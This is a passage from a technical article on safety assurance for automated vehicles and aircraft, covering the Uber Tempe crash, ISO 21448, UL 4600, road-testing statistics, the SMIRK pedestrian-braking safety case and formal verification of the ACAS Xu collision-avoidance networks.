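| **Unknown** | Area 4: an unforeseen situation that the car would handle well | Area 3: an unforeseen situation that the car would handle badly |

Engineers should shrink both hazardous areas during development until the remaining risk is acceptable. For area 2, they look for the conditions that trigger the hazardous behaviour, such as darkness or an unusual outline. They can then improve the function, add a safeguard or restrict the operational design domain, and test whether the change worked. After the crash, Uber changed the prediction software, turned Volvo's braking back on and limited testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

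Area 3 is harder because nobody can write a test for a scenario they haven't thought of. Engineers search for such scenarios by driving on varied roads, generating unusual situations in simulation and studying accidents. Each one they find moves into area 2, where they can work on it.

The search can go on for a long time. Suppose that 100 unknown hazardous scenarios remain and that each occurs once in 10 million miles. Together they occur once in 100,000 miles, so a large test fleet will keep finding them. But fixing one lowers the total rate by only 1%. A driverless fleet can still encounter the others after the developer has fixed every problem it knows about.

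The Tempe crash involved a known hazardous scenario and possibly an unknown one. Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, since it trained its operators for this and they encountered it routinely. It may not have known that its software would keep changing how it classified a person with a bicycle and keep deleting that person's tracking history. Uber could have reduced the risk without knowing this, for example by keeping a separate emergency brake active.

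ISO's committee had decided to close the gap years before the crash, although ISO didn't publish the first version, a publicly available specification, until January 2019, ten months after it. Uber had also planned some of its technical changes before the crash. The crash more clearly influenced Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance on testing automated vehicles. Members of the task force that wrote the guidance told NTSB that Tempe had affected it significantly.

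The 2019 specification would also have been a poor fit for Uber's car. Radlak and colleagues describe its scope as automation levels 1 and 2, in which the driver has to watch the road at all times. Uber was aiming for level 4, in which the system drives without human help within stated conditions. The 2022 standard, which ISO marked for revision in October 2025, extends to higher levels.

### UL 4600: assessing the argument

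ISO 21448 describes how engineers can look for insufficiencies, but somebody still has to judge whether they have found enough. Under UL 4600, an American standard from April 2020, that person assesses a safety case. The safety organisation UL developed the standard with the company Edge Case Research for vehicles that drive without human supervision.

UL 4600 lists the topics a safety case must address, including risk analysis, the design process and validation. According to Radlak and colleagues, it does not prescribe any technology or set a performance level that a vehicle must reach. The assessor judges whether the developer's claims follow from the evidence and whether anything is missing.

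For Uber's tests, one claim might have been that the car would not hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The argument could have rested on Uber's software, a separate braking system and an attentive operator, with evidence for each. An assessor could have asked for test results with people pushing bicycles, proof that the separate braking system was active and records of where operators looked, and would have found serious gaps in all three.

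This might not have happened even if UL 4600 had existed in 2018. The NTSB expected the standard to focus on production vehicles and not to give comprehensive guidance on testing experimental ones, and Arizona did not require Uber to submit a safety plan. A developer can also write a persuasive safety case for a conclusion it has already reached. The standard's list of topics makes it harder to leave out an awkward subject, but it sets no pass mark, so the result depends heavily on the assessor's competence and independence.

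### Why test miles could not settle it beforehand

It might seem simpler to drive the cars until their safety is obvious. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND had calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far that would be. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula for failure-free running, with miles in place of hours, gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher:

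- required distance: 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles
- distance covered by 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph: about 22 million miles a year
- time needed: about 12.5 years

Showing that the cars are actually better takes much longer, unless they are better by a wide margin. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance for demonstrating a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance that the test detects it:

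| What the test counts | No worse than human drivers, with no event during the test | 20% better than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles | 11 billion miles |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles | 161 million miles |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles | 65 million miles |

The 100 cars would need about 500 years to demonstrate the 20% improvement in deaths. Even the shorter test would put the public at risk, since a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to kill three people in 275 million miles. Developers would also change the software many times in 12.5 years, and each change would restart the count.

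Uber's experience in Tempe shows how misleading a good record can be. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles in total. Even if they had driven all of it in automated mode, the absence of a fatal crash would support an upper bound of one death per 187,000 miles, which is almost 500 times the human rate.

Road tests are still useful despite this calculation, because they reveal new scenarios and can quickly expose a very bad system. The calculation also assumes that miles are the only evidence, but developers can test rare situations thousands of times on a track or in simulation. If they use simulation, they have to show that it resembles the road, which is one of the claims in a safety case. The NTSB took a similar view in December 2018, when it told the US Department of Transportation that developers could not demonstrate safety through road testing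 and needed to define safety before they began.

### What driverless fleets have shown since

Driverless taxis have since driven far enough for useful comparisons of injuries with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the taxi operator Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious-injury crashes ran from 39% to 99%, which indicates a clear benefit of uncertain size. Waymo's later figures, up to September 2025, cover 127 million miles and show about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

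These results fit Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Detecting a reduction of 80% or 90% takes far fewer miles than detecting one of 20%, and injuries are much more common than deaths. The data on deaths are still limited. At the average American rate, 56.7 million miles would include about 0.6 deaths, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a better than even chance of recording none. In 127 million miles, the expected number is only 1.4.

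The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo's own staff carried it out, although the company publishes crash data that others can check. Many minor crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so researchers have to estimate their number. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, which makes it a low standard for a new vehicle. The 56.7 million miles exclude motorways and come from cities with little snow. They also combine many software versions, and a fault in the next version could affect the whole fleet at once.

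Even so, this is strong evidence that Waymo's service caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have in those places. It does not apply to another company's cars, and most of it became available only after the service had opened to the public, so regulators still need another basis for deciding whether to allow the first driverless car on the road.

### The United Nations regulation

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted such a basis on 24 June 2026, in two texts. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to the version on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.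 The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, is for countries that write the requirements into their own law, such as the United States.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to document a comprehensive safety case showing that the system can safely perform the whole driving task. Manufacturers must also run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor the vehicles after sale. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Regulation No. 185 is also built around a safety case and a safety management system. When the drafts of both texts came before the forum in March, Japan's representative explained that they relied more on these elements and on monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

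These requirements address much of what went wrong in Tempe. A safety management system covers staffing and supervision, which tests of the car would not assess, and monitoring can reveal scenarios that developers missed. However, approval authorities will need people who can find weak points in an argument that a manufacturer may have spent years preparing. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

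The date the rules take effect is less clear. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), from an association that promotes transport technology, gave late July 2026. But under the treaty behind Regulation No. 185, countries normally have six months to object to a new regulation, which suggests early 2027. A new working group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its agenda, posted on GlobalAutoRegs, includes the safety-case provisions, the safety of the intended functionality, how to compare a system with a competent and careful driver, and end-to-end systems.

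## SMIRK: a published safety case for a learned braking function

The UN rules and UL 4600 both depend on safety cases, but few complete ones for learned components are public. One of them is for SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe how the Swedish research institute RISE and several companies built it in a two-year project. They published the program, the images and the whole argument, so outsiders can check the numbers.

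SMIRK's safety argument follows AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is intended mainly for networks that developers train on labelled data and then freeze.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK has a radar and a forward-facing camera that supplies ten images a second. It goes through five steps:

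1. The radar detects an object, and a program calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, SMIRK examines the latest camera image.
2. A neural network with about 7.5 million parameters, YOLOv5s, looks for a pedestrian and draws a box around any it finds.
3. A second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data.
4. Hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
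5. If the object passes every check, SMIRK brakes at full power.

The third step is an out-of-distribution check. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. This one squeezes the contents of the box into 1,024 numbers, about 3% of the original amount. It rebuilds familiar things well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK rejects the object when the average squared error over all n image values is too large:

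(1/n) × Σ (original value − rebuilt value)² > 0.004

If the values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 in each value gives 0.0025 and the object passes. An error of 0.07 gives 0.0049 and SMIRK rejects it. After one rejection, SMIRK ignores the object permanently, whatever later images show. The check is off within 10 m, where it could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person.

When SMIRK rejects an object, it leaves the braking to the driver. This check can prevent needless braking, but it can't help a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK this way because sudden full braking can also kill, but as a result it may not brake for a pedestrian who looks unusual. Salay and Czarnecki's fallback for low confidence instead treats every doubtful object under 8 feet as a pedestrian.

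SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car travels at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The pedestrian must be upright, so SMIRK is not designed for someone who has fallen on the road.

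Even this small domain produced a large safety case. AMLAS asks for 34 documents, data sets and other items, spread over six stages:

| Stage | What the developers argue | Main evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The right safety requirements apply to the learned component | Hazard analysis, system description, operational design domain |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements capture their intent | Formal inspection of the requirements |
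| 3. Data | The data are good enough for training and testing | Data requirements, three data sets, generation log, automated checks |
| 4. Learning | The model and the way it was trained are suitable | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on new data | Independent test results and log |
| 6. Deployment | It still meets them inside the whole system | Simulated drives, log of known errors |

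### From two hazards to six limits

In a workshop, the partners identified two hazards. One is missing a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The other is "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian, which can also be fatal, and the driver can't counteract it. Borg and colleagues rate both hazards in words, without assigning an ASIL, and conclude that the learned component needs requirements to guard against each.

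On RISE's *SMIRK* project page, the developers assume in their safety argument that everything around the learned component meets ISO 26262. They offer no assurance for outside software tools and forbid any use in a real vehicle.

Several of the numerical limits come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), a study of a self-driving car approaching a crossing.

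| What the tests measure | Limit | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | An illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | Earlier research on monitoring neural networks |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | The same research |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | Gauerhof and colleagues, adapted |
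| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second | Faster processing would hardly shorten the braking distance |

Some of these figures have a clear physical basis. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 m in four seconds, close to the 80 m range. Gauerhof and colleagues chose 50 m for a car travelling at 60 km/h that slows by 20 km/h each second when braking. Stopping at that rate takes about 25 m, which leaves roughly 1.5 seconds before the car must start to brake.

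Other figures were no longer justified when reused in SMIRK. Gauerhof and colleagues accepted one miss in five images because the next component ignores a change that lasts a single image. Their camera took 30 images a second, so five images covered a sixth of a second. In SMIRK, five images cover half a second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 m.

None of the limits is based on a tolerable number of deaths, unlike the pressure tank calculation in the first section. Hawkins and colleagues expect the analysis of the whole system to set the acceptable risk before AMLAS begins. SMIRK's hazard analysis established which errors matter, but the 7% limit on misses doesn't follow from it.

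Reviewers from the partner organisations read the requirements separately and then compared their findings. They added two requirements, that SMIRK must detect pedestrians regardless of size and regardless of appearance. They also used the overlap between their lists to estimate how many problems remained undiscovered. If one reviewer finds ten problems, another finds eight, and four problems are on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they have found 14, which leaves about six. The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find.

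### Data made to order

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements under four headings: the data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The 50 cm limit on position error shows how one requirement leads to another. Labelled boxes in the data mark where each pedestrian is. If a box cut off an arm, a network's error could appear to be within the limit when it was not, so every box must contain the whole person. Oversized boxes would satisfy that rule but label empty road as pedestrian, so a second rule limits each box to 10% more than the smallest possible size in any dimension.

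Gauerhof and colleagues checked a public set of street videos against similar requirements and found that it did not meet them. The set was meant to represent British roads but contained no British crossings and no people with disabilities, and most pedestrians were much closer than 50 m. The network they trained on it had an average miss rate of 29% over a range of settings for false alarms, rising to 47% for people 50 to 75 pixels tall.

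SMIRK's developers avoided these gaps by generating all their images in the simulator. Scripts moved eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, 4,928 in all, with different speeds, angles and distances from 10 to 100 m. Five geometric shapes, standing in for objects that are not pedestrians, crossed the road in another 100 scenarios. The developers divided the figures and shapes among three sets:

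| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The internal test set has 139,526 images and the verification set has 208,884. No human figure appears in more than one set, so the tests measure how well the network handles new people.

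Across all three sets, 50% of the figures are men, 37.5% are women and 12.5% are children. Among pedestrians killed in Sweden, the shares are 57%, 31% and 12%; the developers raised the share of women for fairness. The training set does not have this balance, since it contains only two men, one woman and no children.

### What the tests found

The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the developers set the threshold at 0.448 to keep false detections under the limit on part of the development data. On the internal test set, which included new shapes, the detector alone produced false detections at a rate of 0.42% per image, four times the limit, mainly because of cones and spheres. The out-of-distribution check reduced this to 0.012%.

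Engineers from the company Infotiv, who had not worked on the network, then ran the verification tests. They counted a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlapped enough:

shared area / total area covered by the two boxes ≥ 0.5

Two boxes of the same size score exactly 0.5 when one is shifted sideways from the other by a third of its width. A detection that scores lower counts as false, even if its box contains part of a real person and braking would be right.

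| Verification result | Limit | Detector alone | With out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the performance because its denominator includes images without pedestrians. The complete component detected the pedestrian in 98.0% of the images that contain one.

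SMIRK fails the requirement in the last row. Borg and colleagues report that it met all its requirements, but they tested this one against a limit of 3%, whereas the written requirement allows 1%. Without the out-of-distribution check, the detector meets this requirement but produces twice the permitted number of false detections, so no tested version meets all the requirements as written.

Within 80 m, the check removed 307 false detections, including all those of cubes and pyramids, but it also added about 2,760 missed pedestrians, or nine for each false detection removed. All the added misses were within 50 m, and more than 90% came from the male group, which in this data set consists only of the construction worker. SMIRK missed him in 3.8% of his images with the check, up from 0.08% without it, probably because the autoencoder treated his clothes as unusual. Road workers are likely pedestrians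 on a country road, yet the developers' log of known errors does not mention the male group.

The log includes people at the edge of the image, who are only partly visible. The detector alone missed 16% of them, and the complete component missed 22%. Such cases are rare in the data, with about 1,000 images, but they include anyone who steps into view close to the car. SMIRK had trouble with children mainly beyond 80 m, where it missed 24% of them, compared with 0.8% within 50 m.

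In the last stage, the developers tested complete drives. Their chosen values for distance, speed, direction and appearance allow 2,430 combinations with a pedestrian. They tested 25 scenarios that together include every pair of values at least once, though this selection can miss a failure that requires three particular values together. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m away. SMIRK also braked in 25 randomly altered versions of these scenarios, and it never braked for a shape.

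The formula for failure-free demands turns 50 successes into an upper bound of 3/50, or 6%, on the probability that SMIRK fails to brake. This is within the SIL 1 band, but it overstates the strength of the evidence because the altered versions closely resemble the originals.

### One branch of the argument

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the usual building blocks of a safety case. Besides claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them, these include side claims, which supply further justification or assumptions, and defeaters, which record doubts. SMIRK's developers drew their argument as a diagram in which each claim leads down to more specific ones. One branch runs as follows:

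1. In its operational design domain, the learned component meets the safety requirements that apply to it.
2. It identifies pedestrians whenever the radar reports a collision less than four seconds away.
3. Within 50 m, it misses at most 7% of them.
4. It stays below this limit on verification data that played no part in training.
5. The evidence is the test result of 3.2%.

The result supports the claim above it only if three side claims hold: the testers were independent, the verification data cover the operational design domain, and the test platform resembles the one SMIRK will run on.

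*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as the 2.3% result, which exceeds the 1% limit. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt a claim that doesn't show it to be false. Three undercutting defeaters apply to the branch above.

SMIRK runs only in a simulator, so its test platform matches its platform of use by definition. For a real car, that claim would probably fail because the simulator is unrealistic. Apart from drifting clouds, its scenes contain only what the developers scripted, and every pedestrian has the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues had found earlier that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators. Hawkins and colleagues note that a simulator used to produce data may need its own assurance process.

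The 3.2% comes from more than 90,000 images, but successive images are nearly identical, so misses cluster. The complete component misses about 2% of the time within 80 m. If those misses were independent, 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain more than one. In the tests, 2.3% did, about six times as many. For the detector alone, the observed figure is about 70 times what independence predicts. SMIRK also permanently ignores any object it has rejected, which makes the clustering worse. The images show only three people. Even if those three were a random sample and SMIRK had handled them all perfectly, it could still fail on up to 63% of other appearances (the 95% upper bound, from (1 − p)³ = 0.05).

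The example of the construction worker shows that new clothes alone can cause a shift in the data. The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the autoencoder barely reacted to a small shape on the road, so they switched to the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. The check now runs only after the detector has found something, so it doesn't run if darkness hides a pedestrian from the detector.

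The 3.2% is still a sound measurement of three figures in one simulator, but these doubts limit how far an assessor can apply it beyond those conditions.

### Confirmation bias and unmeasured confidence

People who write a safety case want to reach its conclusion, so they may read doubtful evidence as favourable. Bloomfield and Rushby, who set out a framework for such cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), call this confirmation bias a natural concern. Outside review is a good defence, but it usually happens late and only occasionally. SMIRK's 3% limit may be a simple slip, but it is the kind that authors overlook when they like the result.

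They reply that developers should document the search for defeaters as part of the work, like hazard analysis. Developers can also write a counter-case, an argument that the top claim is false. Anyone writing one for SMIRK would compare each result with the written requirement and look for the group with the most misses, and would quickly find both the 1% limit and the construction worker.

Another objection is that developers rarely state in a safety case how confident a reader should be. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that counts defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine the case. If developers have found ten and resolved nine, they write 9|10. Confidence should rise as they resolve more, but the method does not define by how much. It also gives every defeater equal weight, so resolving nine trivial doubts about file formats would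 count for more than resolving the one about the simulator.

Assessors can instead estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. For example, an assessor might judge that SMIRK's simulator results would be 95% likely if it worked on real roads and 80% likely if it did not. The ratio is only about 1.2, so the results barely support the claim. The calculation shows how weak the evidence is, but both percentages are the assessor's own judgements.

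Recent work has not removed that difficulty. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to large AI models, leaves practitioners to set the thresholds. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. It proposes a written record for each defeater, giving the reason for including it, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact. Developers who dismiss a defeater must also explain why, so that a reviewer can check their reasoning. For SMIRK, a card might record the defeater that the autoencoder rejects unfamiliar work clothes, the assumption that the simulated clothes resemble real ones, and a death as the possible impact.

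The replies answer the criticism about bias better than the criticism about unmeasured confidence. A systematic search finds weaknesses that an author would rather not see, and others can repeat the search, but somebody still has to decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable.

### From one simulated pedestrian to real traffic

*PCICF* (2025), written partly by Volvo Cars staff, addresses some of what SMIRK left out by extending its images from one pedestrian to several. It aims to provide a systematic catalogue of crossing situations that developers of driverless taxis can use to classify what their cars encounter. This could show which situations a safety case does not yet cover, but the catalogue is still synthetic.

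Feifel's doctoral dissertation, defended in December 2025, addresses pedestrian detection for automated driving. Changes in a vehicle's surroundings can expose functional insufficiencies in its network, so Feifel proposes a development method that bases the safety argument on verifiable evidence.

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports what Siemens learned from a case study of a driverless regional train, where learned obstacle detection would do part of the driver's job. SMIRK's fallback would not work there, because nobody is in the cab to take over when the system rejects an unfamiliar object. The train would have to slow down or stop instead, so a false rejection would delay it, whereas in SMIRK a false rejection can leave a pedestrian unprotected.

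## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a neural network

SMIRK's safety case relies on tests of a sample of images. When a network is small and its inputs are a few physical measurements, engineers can sometimes prove that it responds correctly to every input in a stated range. The best-known example is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which helps unmanned aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems designed to succeed TCAS, the collision avoidance system that all large commercial aircraft must carry.

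Once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the danger of a wrong advisory turning the aircraft towards the other one (the "intruder").

### From two gigabytes to under three megabytes

The designers used an optimisation program to score each advisory in advance for every situation, balancing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation in the resulting table and picks the advisory with the best score. Seven values describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

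The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes, as Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report. The designers thinned it out where neighbouring scores were similar, but it was still large:

- 120 million situations × 5 advisories = 600 million scores
- 600 million scores × 4 bytes = 2.4 GB

Older certified aircraft computers would need a version of the table under about 120 MB, so Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce its scores. Their final design uses 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB, about a thousandth of the table's size.

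Small errors in the scores can change the advice. If the best advisory has a score of 10 and the next best 9.5, errors of 0.3 in opposite directions would swap them. Julian and colleagues used a loss function that penalises such errors more heavily. In an early version with one large network, this raised agreement with the table on turning advisories from 72–74% to 90–94%. That network still chose a different advisory from the table in 2% of all situations, or about 2.4 million.

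Some of the differences were improvements, because a network interpolates smoothly between neighbouring points in the table. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision. Over ten million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, practically the same as the table's 1.47. The first set of 45 small networks had 1.85, so compressing the table can increase the risk of collision.

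### Requirements that engineers can write down

Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, because the choice of network already accounts for the other two values. Engineers understand all five quantities, so they can write a requirement such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, never advise clear of conflict". According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software formulated such properties themselves. To write a requirement about pedestrians in camera images, engineers would first have to define a pedestrian in terms of hundreds of thousands of brightness values, none of which means anything alone.

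The table also serves as a specification, since it contains the intended answer for 120 million situations. Developers can compare the networks with it at each of these points, but real aircraft are almost always between the points, where a network could still do something unexpected. The table itself may contain mistakes, which a network that copied it perfectly would reproduce.

### How Reluplex covers every input

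*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that also covers the inputs between tested points. Two of the networks' developers, Julian and Kochenderfer, were on the team. The Reluplex program searches a region of inputs for one that violates a property. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds throughout the region.

The search is possible because each unit in these networks has only two states. If its total is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero. Otherwise, it is on and outputs the total unchanged. Once the search fixes which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula.

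Suppose a tiny network takes a distance d in kilometres and has two units, a and b:

- a = max(0, d − 2)
- b = max(0, d − 4)
- output y = a − 2b

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2 for any distance from 0 to 5 km. Two units give four cases:

| Unit a | Unit b | Distances covered | Output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 2 km | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 2 to 4 km | d − 2 | 2 |
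| On | On | 4 to 5 km | 6 − d | 2 |
| Off | On | None, since d cannot be below 2 and above 4 | – | – |

The output stays at or below 2 in every case, so the property holds for the whole range. With a limit of 1.8, the property would fail, for example at 3.9 km, where the output is 1.9. Tests at 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 km would not have found this failure, because the highest output among them is 1.5.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, each either on or off, which gives 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases. Reluplex avoids checking nearly all of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear equations and inequalities, and at first allows solutions in which some units break the on/off rule. It then tries to repair those units by adjusting their values, and splits a unit into two cases only after several repairs. It also calculates the range of each unit's total. If the total can't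 be negative anywhere in the region, the unit is always on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that they often had to split only about 10% of the units, because the ranges then determined whether each of the others was on or off.

Earlier specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of units.

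### What Reluplex proved

They tested ten properties, some on nearly all of the 45 networks and others on a single one:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; violated by 35 |
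| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder close ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four properties of particular regions, such as "strong right" for a nearby intruder approaching from the left | 1 each | All proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
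| Large vertical separation and previous advisory "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The last violation was a real error. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Katz and colleagues report that the other 35 violations were acceptable behaviour, which means the property was too strict. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

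The proofs also cover less than their descriptions suggest. "Close ahead and approaching" means a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet (about 460 to 550 m), with the aircraft flying almost straight at each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet (590 m) per second. They would meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would change the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The proof that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" here is reassuring, but it does not show that they advised a turn while there was still time for it to help.

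### Collisions in the complete loop

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory. In flight, the aircraft starts to turn, the situation changes, and a second later another of the 45 networks may give the next advisory. Bak and Tran (2022) examined this whole loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed each advisory immediately and exactly, and that the intruder flew straight at constant speed. A near-collision meant that the two aircraft came within 500 feet (about 150 m) horizontally with no vertical separation. A real system has to cope with much more, but it should at least be safe under these easy conditions.

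Bak and Tran worked backwards from the near-collisions:

1. They divided all possible near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and vertical motion.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier situations to see which ones produced the advisory that led to the near-collision. Rounding the situations to a grid kept the number of runs finite.
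4. They repeated this second by second until no earlier situation was left or the intruder was beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet (18.5 km).

If the chain reached the edge of the range, it formed a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision. Bak and Tran then replayed that path on the original networks, without rounding, to check that rounding had not caused the near-collision.

The search usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, the networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, a fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving clear of its path when the system turned the aircraft back into it and created a collision risk.

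In a third near-collision, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the end. At that moment the intruder's direction passed from just above −180 degrees to just below +180. These directions are almost the same, but they are at opposite ends of the input scale. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

Random simulation was much less effective at finding such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 near-collisions on average. With the aircraft closing vertically, simulation needed about 20 million encounters to find a single near-collision. The simulations also missed the more extreme cases. In 150 million same-altitude encounters, every near-collision involved an aircraft flying slower than 453 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

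Bak and Tran did prove that the system with rounded inputs has no near-collisions if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). The proof took 32 minutes. However, few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, and at 964 feet per second the original networks again had a near-collision. Engineers could also build the rounding into the finished product. The system would then behave like a large table, and they could check it by running the networks, whatever their size or type.

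These results show that the prototype can cause a collision even with perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns. They do not show that aircraft would be safer without the system, since it can prevent many collisions and still cause a few. They also do not show that the networks are worse than the table, because Bak and Tran did not search the table in the same way. The limited range, for instance, may be a weakness of the original design.

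Proving properties of a component does not prove that the whole system is safe. None of the properties that Reluplex proved covers a faster intruder approaching from behind, so the aircraft can still turn into the intruder's path even if all of those proofs are correct. The safety function here includes the sensors, the choice among 45 networks, their advice over a minute or more, and how quickly the aircraft turns, just as the one in the first section's blade example included the switch, the circuit, the motor and the brake. Engineers could add a property for intruders from behind, but they would first have to know that it was needed, and analysing the whole loop is one way to find out.

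### Larger networks and longer loops

The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard test for verification tools, which now compete every year. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, or six hours in total. In 2017, the checks that Reluplex completed took about ten days.

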